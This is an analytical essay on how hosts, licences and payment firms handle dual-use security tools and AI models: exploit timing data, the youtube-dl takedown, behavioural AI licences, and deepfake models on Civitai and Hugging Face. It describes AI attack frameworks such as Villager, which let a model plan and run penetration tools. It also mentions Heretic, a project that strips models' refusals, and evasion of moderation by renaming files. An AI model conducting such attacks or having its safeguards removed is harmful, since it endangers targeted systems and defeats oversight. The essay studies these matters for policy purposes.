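Metasploit's maintainers also prefer to keep automation out of the framework. Earlier features that tried to run many exploits automatically "rarely did what users expected" and became very hard to configure, so the maintainers left it to others to write programs that choose and combine the modules. They did this for practical reasons, not to keep attacks difficult, but it meant that a user still needed to know what to do next.

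### What a copyright claim changed

Someone who complains about an exploit has to persuade GitHub that its policy applies, but a copyright owner can also put the company under legal pressure. In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and similar sites, after the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, demanded its removal.

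The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a host from liability for what its users post if the host removes infringing material when the owner complains. But youtube-dl contained none of the record companies' music, so the RIAA relied on a different section, 1201, which forbids tools for getting around digital locks. The RIAA also said that the program's documentation encouraged people to pirate particular songs.

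EFF, an American digital-rights group that represented the maintainers, told GitHub that youtube-dl used YouTube's system as intended and did not break a lock. For some videos, YouTube's page includes a small program that calculates a number, which the viewer's browser sends back to request the video. youtube-dl ran the same calculation. Its code listed the titles and addresses of commercial songs only to test that downloading worked, but the maintainers replaced them anyway. Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl* adds that youtube-dl did not decrypt the protected streams that services such as Netflix use.

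GitHub restored youtube-dl the next month. It accepted that people had many legitimate uses for the program, such as preserving evidence of human rights abuses and slowing videos down for accessibility. The company applied much the same reasoning to exploits a few months later.

GitHub also promised to have technical experts review future claims under section 1201, and to let owners dispute them before it removed anything. It had taken youtube-dl down first, and the maintainers then needed lawyers to get it back. The new process is closer to the exploit policy, under which a tool stays up until GitHub finds serious abuse. But the process depends on GitHub being willing to take some legal risk for its users, and a smaller host might delete the project instead.

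### Do public exploits help attackers more than defenders?

People have argued about this for years with little evidence. Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, summarised both positions. Critics say free attack tools save criminals the work of writing their own. Supporters say the tools teach defenders, equip penetration testers and bring new people into an understaffed profession.

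Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, investigated who uses open-source attack tools. He built a program that turned dozens of open-source attack libraries into patterns of compiled code, then searched Intezer's malware database for those patterns. He combined the matches with cases that other security companies had reported. Information Security Buzz (2020) reports a total of 129 tools, with users ranging from minor malware gangs to hackers working for governments.

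This is good evidence that attackers of every kind use public tools, but it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without them. A government's hackers could probably write their own replacement, while a minor gang might give up or buy one. Litvak's map also left out the penetration tests and training courses that used the same tools, so it can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

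Public tools also make attackers easier to recognise. Intezer told The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* that it had found programs from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that had gone almost undetected, by searching for a public library the group had used. HITB's *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* describes a talk that credited such tools with helping the "more mature detection community". This helps organisations that have people to write detection rules. A small company without such staff benefits only if its security supplier passes the benefit on.

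Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4% had one within a year. Half of the exploits appeared within two days, but the average was 91 days because some took much longer. A host that wants to stop an exploit from spreading therefore often has very little time, and even six hours, as in Jang's case, may be too long.

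The best-known data on attacks comes from *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, a 2021 report by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, a company that sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The report covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. The figures below convert its percentages to counts per 1,000 flaws.

| | Recorded attacks | No recorded attacks | Total |
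|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No public exploit found | 24 | 911 | 935 |

Attackers used 20% of the flaws with a public exploit and under 3% of the others. But about two-thirds of the flaws they used had no public exploit, so attackers don't depend on public exploits. Kenna Security recorded nearly 15 times as much attack activity against flaws with a public exploit as against those without one, across six times as many organisations.

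Researchers don't choose flaws at random. They are more likely to write exploits for flaws that are serious, easy to use and present in popular software, and attackers prefer those flaws for the same reasons. To make the groups more alike, the report compares only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and finds a bigger difference, of nearly 30 times, but the groups would still differ in many other ways. Some of the recorded activity also came from penetration testers, who use public exploits, and some was aimed at organisations that didn't run the software.

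### Does it matter if the exploit comes before the patch?

For *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, published in 2020, Kenna Security and Cyentia followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. Organisations fixed half of their vulnerable machines within about a month of a patch coming out. Attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations they would eventually target. But when the exploit appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier.

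The researchers offered three possible explanations. Early publication might make people fix their systems sooner, help them notice attacks already under way, or help attackers start sooner. In the 2021 report, with more data, the shift had grown to 98 days. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit came first and 53 days to fix the others. Rules for detecting attacks also arrived later when the exploit came first. The researchers rejected the two explanations that favoured early publication and concluded that it harms defenders.

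That conclusion may be right, but these comparisons don't prove it. Both reports measure the timing of attacks from the day of the patch, so a late patch alone can produce the same result. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0, someone publishes an exploit on day 10, and attacks begin on day 40. If the patch came out on day 0, the exploit came after the patch and the attacks began 40 days after it. If the patch came out on day 60, the exploit came before the patch and the attacks began 20 days before it. Measured from the patch, the attacks seem to begin 60 days earlier in the second case, although they began on the same day in both.

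A late patch could also explain the slower repairs, because Kenna Security measured repair time from the day the flaw was published, including any days before a patch existed. In other cases the attacks may come first, and a researcher has more reason to publish an exploit for an unpatched flaw if attackers are already using it.

Jang's exploit came after both the patch and the first attacks, so the 98-day figure has little bearing on it. The finding that half of vulnerable machines were still unpatched after a month is more relevant to cases like his. The researchers recommended leaving more time between a patch and an exploit, and praised Google's Project Zero for adding 30 days before it publishes details.

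Newer figures show more exploitation but don't establish its cause. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) reports that about 15 newly published flaws a month entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws from January to May 2025, 23% more than in 2024. A better test would compare similar flaws before and after a large publisher of exploits changed its waiting period, since that change wouldn't depend on how attractive each flaw was to attackers.

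Even so, the evidence seems good enough to justify holding back a working exploit until users have had a few weeks to patch. Waiting may prevent attacks, as the researchers argue, and if they are wrong, it only delays some testing and teaching by a month. This argument doesn't apply to Mimikatz or Metasploit as a whole, because there is no single patch to wait for and a general delay would deprive testers of the tools for as long as it lasted.

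### AI attack frameworks

Since 2025, developers have openly shared frameworks in which an AI model chooses and runs the attack tools. On July 23, 2025, a group called Cyberspike uploaded one, Villager, to PyPI. It connects models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to the tools in Kali Linux, a free system for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides it into tasks, carries them out and makes a new plan when something fails. Metasploit's maintainers had left this kind of automation to others.

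Cyberspike presented its products as tools for authorised testing. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, were suspicious, and some of their reasons are good. They found no ordinary trace of the company behind the name. An earlier Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT, an open-source program for controlling other people's computers that has been popular with attackers since it appeared on GitHub in 2019. Villager also erases its activity records after a day. But the person who uploaded it used to enter hacking competitions, as many legitimate security researchers do.

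Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells protection against AI-driven attacks. They describe Villager as already in active use, but their evidence is that copies had turned up on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, which shows that somebody had the files and wanted them checked. They name no victim and no criminal group that had used Villager. The OECD's *Chinese AI Tool 'Villager' Automates and Scales Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the tool as letting both legitimate and malicious users carry out sophisticated attacks. This is a claim about what people could do with Villager, and AI wrote the entry's summary.

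The download count is also weak evidence, and nobody knows how many people ran the tool. Straiker recorded 10,030 downloads in about seven weeks, or roughly 200 a day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* gave a slightly higher total. But during its investigation Straiker saw only a little over 200 every three days, so most of the downloads must have come at other times, perhaps soon after the upload, when mirrors and security scanners automatically collect new packages.

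A more specific accusation concerns HexStrike AI, a similar tool that its developer shares on GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Check Point found attackers trying to use it against recently disclosed flaws. These attempts may not have succeeded, but they show that criminals were interested almost as soon as the tool appeared.

Villager was still on PyPI when Straiker published its report in September 2025, and the report mentions no action by the registry. PyPI's process for malicious packages is designed to protect the people who install them, but Villager is meant to be used against other people. GitHub's policy also gives the company little reason to act against HexStrike AI, because attackers who run a tool on their own computers are not using GitHub to deliver an attack, and the policy treats an AI framework like any other dual-use project.

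Straiker fears that criminals will adopt Villager as they did Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for penetration testers. But Cobalt Strike was never open source, so keeping a tool off public hosts doesn't guarantee that criminals won't get it. Besides, most of Villager's parts were already public. Villager connects them, and a competent programmer with a current coding model could probably repeat that work fairly quickly.

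The strongest reason to worry about these frameworks is that they reduce the skill an attacker needs. Someone using a published exploit still has to find a target, adapt the code and decide what to do after getting in. If a model can do all of that, some people who could never have used Metasploit properly could carry out an attack. None of the studies from 2020 and 2021 measured this, because the tools they covered needed a person to operate them.

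A framework like Villager depends on a model, so someone other than the framework's host may be able to intervene. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can notice the abuse and close the account. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a user with enough computing power can run one privately without an account that the company could close.

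## Can a licence forbid harmful use?

A developer who gives away a model's weights can still attach conditions through a licence, even though they can't close a user's account. A licence is the copyright holder's permission to copy, change and use a work, and in principle the holder could refuse that permission to anyone who uses the work to do harm. Open-source communities have mostly declined to do this, but many AI developers have tried it since 2022.

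### Freedom for any purpose

The Free Software Foundation, set up in 1985 to promote software that its users control, says every program should give its users four freedoms, the first of which is to run it for any purpose. The Open Source Definition protects the same freedom by barring licences from excluding people (point 5) or fields of use (point 6). The Open Source Initiative tells developers who ask whether they can stop "evil people" from using their program that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". Its notes on the definition allow a licence to remind people of export controls, but not to make obeying them a condition.

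Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* gives the Free Software Foundation's reasons for opposing licences that forbid harmful uses. A clause against fraud adds nothing, because fraud is already a crime. A clause against torture fails because the torturer is often a state, and the licence depends on that state's courts. People disagree about most other uses. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using the software to cause pain to animals with a backbone, while Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. If every author added a personal ban, anyone running a system with hundreds of components would have to check every licence before each new task. Stallman thinks most people would give up and buy proprietary software.

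Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) makes a more practical objection. "Hacking" can mean a clever repair or a break-in, so an employee who finds the word in a licence has to ask a manager, who will probably ask a lawyer. Even if they approve, the delay discourages people from using the software. The clause also won't deter someone who already risks prison for breaking into computers, because they won't worry about infringing copyright.

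These arguments work well against licence terms that ban crimes. They are weaker against terms that ban harmful but legal uses, where a licence might add to what the law forbids. Stallman opposes those terms on moral grounds, arguing that software authors shouldn't have such power over other people, any more than a pen maker should control what its customers write. Some developers reject that position.

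### "Good, not Evil"

The best-known licence clause forbidding harmful use may have been a joke. Douglas Crockford added the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text. He used the result, known as the JSON licence, for several popular tools that handle JavaScript code and JSON, a common data format. Fontana's *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* reports that Crockford refused many requests to change the licence, but boasted of giving IBM special permission to use one tool for evil.

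Some people thought the JSON licence's "Good, not Evil" clause was unenforceable and could be ignored. The Free Software Foundation wouldn't assume that, and classed the licence as non-free. The Apache Software Foundation accepted the JSON library for Java for years, until a member complained in October 2016 that the licence was putting off people who wanted to build on Apache's software. Apache then banned new uses of the library and gave existing projects several months to replace it. The *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* objects to such restrictions because they don't define who decides whether a use is allowed. The library's newer versions have been in the public domain since 2022. The clause made work for many well-meaning programmers, and the accounts cited here don't mention anyone it stopped from using the software for harm.

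### The ethical-source movement

Coraline Ada Ehmke made a serious attempt to forbid harmful use when she created the Hippocratic License in 2019. Its original text, quoted in *First Do No Harm* (2019), forbids activities that "actively and knowingly" harm people in violation of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ehmke also co-founded the Organization for Ethical Source, a non-profit that helps developers control how others use their work. She argues that the older rule treats technology as neutral, and that this is hard to defend when large companies, governments and armies depend on open source. On this view, an author has obligations to the people a program affects as well as to those who run it.

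The Hippocratic License's use of human rights law was meant to avoid the vagueness of "good" and "evil". *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020) finds the borrowed declarations too general and advises authors to write their own rules of conduct, however hard that is. Version 3.0, announced in Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021), partly does this by adapting standards from several treaties and letting projects add modules on subjects such as labour rights. It is also meant to let victims of abuse sue the software's user themselves, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on a volunteer maintainer.

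The Organization for Ethical Source says that the licence deliberately departs from the Open Source Definition, and that nobody can be certain it is enforceable until a court rules. The lab offers free advice but can't take cases to court. In a preview copy of the licence's FAQ, the organization also concedes Stallman's point about states, saying that legal remedies of any kind are unlikely to deter a government that violates human rights. Some supporters value the licence for other reasons. One member of its working group called it a symbol and a tool that employees can use to make demands of their own companies.

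### Banned uses in AI licences

AI developers revived the idea with Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. A typical RAIL licence gives broad permission to use, copy and change a model, then lists forbidden uses. In OpenRAIL, the version that otherwise lets anyone reuse the model, Gorwa and Veale found bans on predicting criminality, inferring sensitive facts about a person, predicting someone's health to set insurance prices, and making realistic images of people or events without disclosing that they are artificial. Anyone who breaks one of these bans loses permission to use the model.

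The list of banned uses also has to apply to modified versions of the model. Open source already had a similar rule, called copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to use the original licence. OpenRAIL applies this rule only to the banned uses. If a laboratory releases an image model and a hobbyist fine-tunes it to draw portraits, the hobbyist can choose other terms for the new model but must include the laboratory's list. A company that builds on the hobbyist's version must include it too.

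*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) describes a website where developers can assemble a licence that forbids harmful uses from 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. People made 308 licences there in 14 months. Clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware were the most popular. A broad ban on making malware could also apply to a penetration tester who asks a model for an exploit. GitHub ran into the same problem with its draft policy in 2021.

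Companies also write their own terms, which often include business conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 4, in the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, bans uses including spam, fake reviews and impersonation without consent. Some versions also require the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Open Source Initiative cites point 6 in objecting to the use policy, and point 5 in objecting to a restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

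Other companies' licences have stranger terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "living beings in any way", which is so broad that it seems to prohibit using the model for pest control. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, exists only in Chinese and requires users everywhere to obey Chinese law.

### Are these licences spreading?

The share of model repositories on Hugging Face that used an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. Much of the rise probably came from people fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under such a licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found that image generators were the most common type of model with such use restrictions. RAIL licences ranked second by number of repositories but only fourth by downloads, so some of the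 most popular models did not use them.

McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models in 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% had licences with behavioural clauses and 61.5% had standard open-source licences. These must be percentages of the licensed models, because only 38% of all the models had any licence. Licences with behavioural clauses therefore covered about 4.6% of all models. That looks like a fall since January 2023, even though the newer count uses a broader definition that includes the terms for Llama and Google's Gemma models. The size of the fall is uncertain because the counts may differ in other ways too. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, which could be true of the number of models but not of their share.

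Several leading developers have chosen standard licences. DeepSeek put behavioural clauses on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi used standard terms, though Microsoft separately asks people to take care with high-risk uses. Stable Diffusion moved to an open-source licence and then back to a restrictive one. Meta, whose Llama terms were among the best known, made its newer Muse Spark model proprietary. McDuff and colleagues think developers are wary of clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Customers' lawyers also know the MIT licence, which makes models released under it easier to adopt.

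A developer who regrets choosing a standard licence can't easily undo that choice. The Organization for Ethical Source explains, about its own licence, that new terms don't bind people who received the software under the old ones.

### The models that made Xi Jinping sing

In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models apparently designed to produce recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. One was named after Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear Xi's critics compare him to. The uploader had used SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion, free software for making one voice sing like another, whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face's staff cited that prohibition, because the company's content rules allow it to restrict anything that violates an applicable licence. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder who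 removed one of the models also cited the company's rule against impersonation without consent.

Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether the objection came from the software's authors, a government or somebody else. Hugging Face published one request with parts blacked out, and none for the Winnie the Pooh model. 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, were still available. Its report came weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked the site. This shows that the staff applied the ban on politics unevenly, but it doesn't prove that the company was trying to please China.

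GitHub had faced a similar demand in 2021, when a Beijing industry association asked it to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, for breaking Chinese law. Gorwa and Veale could still reach many of the listed projects from Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A host can easily recognise a demand based on Chinese law as censorship and limit its response to China. A breach of licence looks like a private matter between developers, but Hugging Face's removal applied everywhere, including in countries where mocking a politician is legal.

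Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences that it will enforce, so its staff could have to interpret any phrase a developer has put in a licence, including "political" and "evil". Gorwa and Veale consider this a more expensive and less consistent way to moderate content. Moderating through licences also leaves gaps, because a harmful model may be released with no restrictive terms to enforce. But Gorwa and Veale suggest that vague clauses might give someone whose likeness appears in fake pornography an argument for removing the model that made it.

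### Has anyone gone to court?

Open-source developers do sue over licences. Harald Welte won a series of cases in Germany over the GNU General Public License, the main copyleft licence. But those cases concern duties such as publishing source code, which an outsider can often check by examining the product. Even these claims can be hard to prove. In 2016 a German court dismissed a claim by the Linux developer Christoph Hellwig against the software company VMware because he hadn't identified exactly which lines in its product were his.

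A behavioural clause is harder to check, since the evidence may be on the user's computer. McDuff and colleagues point out that existing scanners can find licensed code but are poor at showing how people use it. They suggest that hidden marks in a model or its output might eventually help trace misuse.

No court is known to have ruled on a behavioural clause in an open model's licence. A 2025 lawsuit over a private data licence involves a fairly similar dispute. Fastcase, a legal research company, accused Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers, of using its data in ways the licence didn't allow. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Fastcase ended the licence, while Alexi denied any breach and asked the court to restore it. Each company knew who the other was and had a business to protect, which is rarely true of an open model's developer and its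 users.

The case of Heretic, a project that removes language models' tendency to refuse requests, is less clear. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, says the project deleted all its modified Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. AI Productivity suspects that the Llama licence was involved but says the legal claims were not fully public. Meta may have been enforcing its use policy, or only its naming rules. Either way, the notice could only make Heretic delete its own copies, and people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

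### Who takes any notice?

Licences have most influence over organisations that would rather not break them. A large company has lawyers who read the terms, customers who may ask about them, and assets that a court can reach. A clause can also express what a community expects. PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, says it prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use. But such a statement is weak if nobody enforces it. Faceswap's developers wrote that their well-known deepfake program wasn't for "inappropriate content", while some contributors worked on it through anonymous accounts. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), a developer of a deepfake tool says he can't stop people using it in ways he disagrees with.

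If a licence forbids fraud, a gang that downloads an open model and uses it to write fraudulent emails loses its licence immediately, but its copy of the model still works. The developer would have to learn about the fraud, identify the gang, find a court with power over it and win an order to stop it using the model. By then the police would have most of what they needed to prosecute the gang for fraud, which carries a much heavier penalty, so the licence's ban adds almost nothing.

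A licence restriction could be more useful against an insurer that used a model to predict customers' health in a country where that was legal. The law wouldn't stop the insurer, but the licence might, and there would be a known company to sue. Someone would still have to discover what the insurer was doing and pay for the case.

Stallman advises worried authors to leave out features they don't want people to use. McDuff and colleagues expect some AI developers, unable to track what users do, to try something similar by making their models perform badly at particular harmful tasks.

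## How do model-sharing sites decide what to host?

In practice, the site that hosts a harmful model usually decides whether it stays available, because a licence can't take it out of circulation. Hugging Face is the largest model-hosting site. Civitai specialises in models that make images, and GitHub stores many of the programs people run alongside models.

All three face the difficulty that Gorwa and Veale described, that a model contains content and is also a tool. A moderator can't check a model by looking at it, as they could a photograph, because the file is a long list of numbers, and running the model shows only how it answers the requests the moderator thought of. Any harm happens later, on somebody else's computer, where the host can't see it. Hosts therefore rely heavily on information the uploader provides, such as the model's name, description, tags and example pictures, which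 works as long as the uploader is honest.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face in June 2022 with a description that warned people what it would produce, and he published a video about using it to post on 4chan. Researchers objected on the model's public discussion page, partly because his bots had interacted with people who didn't know they were talking to a machine. Others defended the upload as a tool for research.

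Hugging Face first tried a partial limit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that after a long internal debate the company would leave the model up because of the warnings, but would switch off the feature that let visitors try it in a web browser. This stopped curious people from trying the model on the site, but anyone able to run bots on a message board could still download the files. Soon afterwards the company blocked downloads as well.

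Hugging Face later published a fuller written policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents the rules, which staff from several teams drafted with consent as a core value. Consent is a good test for fake pictures of real people, who can say whether they agreed to them. It helps less with GPT-4chan or a model that writes malware, because the people harmed usually don't appear in the model.

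### What Hugging Face's policy allows

Staff can act immediately against content that the current policy lists as restricted. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, part of an archive of companies' terms, mentions sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and other people's private information. Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, covers content designed to break into systems and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The second half of that clause, read literally, could apply to any good coding model, a fault it shares with GitHub's old rule on exploits.

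The company may moderate other content as machine learning changes, according to a clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, but it doesn't specify which content this would cover.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) explains that staff assess uncertain cases by looking at a model's origin, how its developers have handled it, and how people have used it. On that basis, GPT-4chan did badly on origin and use. Kilcher's handling of it was mixed, since he described the model openly but also ran the bots himself.

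If users flag a model as high risk, staff can show it less prominently, disable it, or ask the owner to gate it or make it private. People must log in and accept conditions before downloading a gated model's files, and the owner can choose to approve each person individually. Gating suits a laboratory that wants to know who has its model. It is much weaker when the owner is the problem, because the owner decides whom to approve. Even a careful owner can't stop an approved user from uploading an ungated copy.

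Most reports to Hugging Face are public. The company's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a discussion on the model's own page. In one such discussion, *Illegal or restricted content*, staff member no-mad asked the owner of a hosted program to add safeguards after several complaints, and warned of further action if nothing changed. Public reports let other people add evidence and let the owner answer. But a woman who finds a model of herself would draw attention to it by complaining there, though the company also accepts reports by email.

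An owner who disagrees with a decision can write to the company's legal address. According to ConductAtlas, users may also be able to take the dispute to a certified outside body. The policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint, and the terms of service let the company remove content at its sole discretion. An owner accused of infringing copyright has more definite rights than one accused of building a dangerous tool. If the owner files a valid objection to a copyright complaint, the person who complained has 14 U.S. business days to go to court.

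### Deepfake tools on GitHub

Fake sexual images have tested these rules more than any other harm. A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person. GitHub still hosts faceswap, one of the first free programs for making deepfakes. It puts one person's face on another's body in a video.

By contrast, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its maker had withdrawn it within days, after the press noticed it, and other people had then posted the copies. People had used both programs to humiliate women, but DeepNude could only make fake nudes, whereas faceswap could also be used for things like film parodies.

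GitHub's current rule is similar. It bans projects that are designed for making sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or that encourage or suggest doing so. Its staff look at how a project is set up and advertised, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users. This is stricter than GitHub's approach to exploits, where it presumes good intentions. The difference seems reasonable, since companies hire people to attack their networks but nobody can authorise a fake nude of someone else. A developer can still avoid much of this scrutiny by writing a bland description.

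For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven participants in one deepfake project, including developers, moderators and users, about what they thought they could do about misuse. The project's GitHub page condemned non-consensual pornography, and its moderators immediately banned anyone who discussed sexual material in its chat rooms.

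The participants thought they could do little beyond that. Several blamed the project's licence, the GNU General Public License. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. The leaders had considered a filter to block pornographic images, but many participants thought somebody would remove it. One leader believed a filter would make matters worse, because users would move to a fork with no moderators or ethical rules. Others thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did. A leader made the same argument about the project's probable use in an attempt to influence an election, saying the people responsible would otherwise have found another program.

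These arguments are weaker than the participants thought. The licence lets other people remove a filter, but the original developers can still include one. A filter that takes an experienced programmer an hour to remove would still stop many people who need a tutorial to install the program. The project's ban on helping with pornography worked in the same way, since banned users could keep the software but lost the advice. The researchers picked this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake developers may well do less.

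One participant thought filters had more potential in deepfake services that run on a company's own servers, because the company can check the pictures people upload.

### Counting the deepfake models

Face-swapping programs later gave way to an easier method, which is to fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of one person so that it will draw that person in any situation. This is usually done with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the generator unchanged and produces a small file of adjustments to load with it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that this can be done with as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

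The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted these models in two ways. First they collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. The tag was misleading, because one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

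They then hand-labelled 15,349 reasonably popular models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open image generators, using each model's name and description.

| Host | Models examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 3.8% |
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18.5% |

About 96% of the deepfake models in this sample depicted women. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers set different popularity limits for each site and looked only at LoRA files on Civitai, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

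The count can't show how many of these models people used for pornography. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had good reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules at the time prohibited showing real people in a suggestive way. The site applied this rule to the example pictures on a model's page, so a model with decent pictures could stay even if its description said that its maker had trained it on pornography. Hawkins and colleagues had to rely on the labels because, for ethical reasons, they did not generate any images themselves.

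Civitai did better at keeping out models suited to making sexual images of minors. It told the child-protection group Thorn that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload such models, and the researchers found no models for realistic images of minors. The site had a much stronger reason to look for these models because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere.

### Civitai's ban and the copies

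In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with this material. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, which is roughly consistent with the Oxford count of almost 2,400 uploads a month at the end of 2024.

In the short time before the deletions, hundreds of people organised on Discord, a chat service, to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Somebody wrote a program to move the models in batches and shared it on Hugging Face too. The group gave the copies names like "LORA" or "Test model" so that nobody could find them there by searching for a celebrity's name. It also ran a separate website that listed the original names and pictures and linked to the copies.

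Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had kept a list of the deleted models. Using their list and the group's website, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The list included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so Hugging Face could also have found exact copies by comparing hashes, without judging any pictures. These uploaders hadn't needed to alter the files, but changing a few numbers in each one would defeat such a search.

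It is less clear which rule the copies broke. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause in Hugging Face's policy that prohibits content published without the consent of the people represented, and thought it probably covered every such model. 404 Media read the policy as banning non-consensual sexual content but not models of real people as such. Two of the copies were models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire.

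Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models that clearly broke the policy, including one for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. A Hugging Face spokeswoman asked people to report such content. After Transformer sent a list of URLs, the company removed some of the models but left others, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. The next year, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, linked to a June 2026 report that the site was hosting tools for making fake nudes of senior American politicians.

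Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find. The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, although there may be more. Someone looking for a model of a particular woman could no longer find one by searching her name on a popular site. They had to know about the group's index, which probably put off casual users more than determined ones.

Within a few weeks, the payment companies had got Civitai to remove the deepfake models, which researchers, journalists and the women in the pictures had not managed to do. They had this power because Civitai depends on customers paying by card. Hawkins and colleagues found that the deepfake models had received tips worth roughly $1,500 in total, in a currency that the site sells, so keeping them was hardly worth losing card payments. Hugging Face seems not to have faced the same threat, and the law put little pressure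 on it either. An EU ban on nudification apps, for example, did not apply until December 2026. Pressure from payment companies is effective but crude. They don't have to hear appeals or explain where they draw the line, and Civitai's new rule also removed models that nobody was using for pornography.

### Malicious code inside model files

Some model files, like malicious packages, harm the person who downloads them. A host can check for this by examining the file itself, without having to trust its description.

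The oldest danger comes from pickle, a common format for saving data in Python. A pickle file contains its author's instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and loading the file runs them. These instructions can include finding and running a function on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the computer when someone opens it.

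Safetensors, a newer format, removes this danger because its files hold the model's numbers and a table describing how to arrange them, but no instructions for the loading program to run. Many developers still use pickle. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, checked 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had all published some.

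Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the results on its site. Qin and colleagues collected these results for the 9,544 pickle files in their sample.

| Hugging Face's verdict | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

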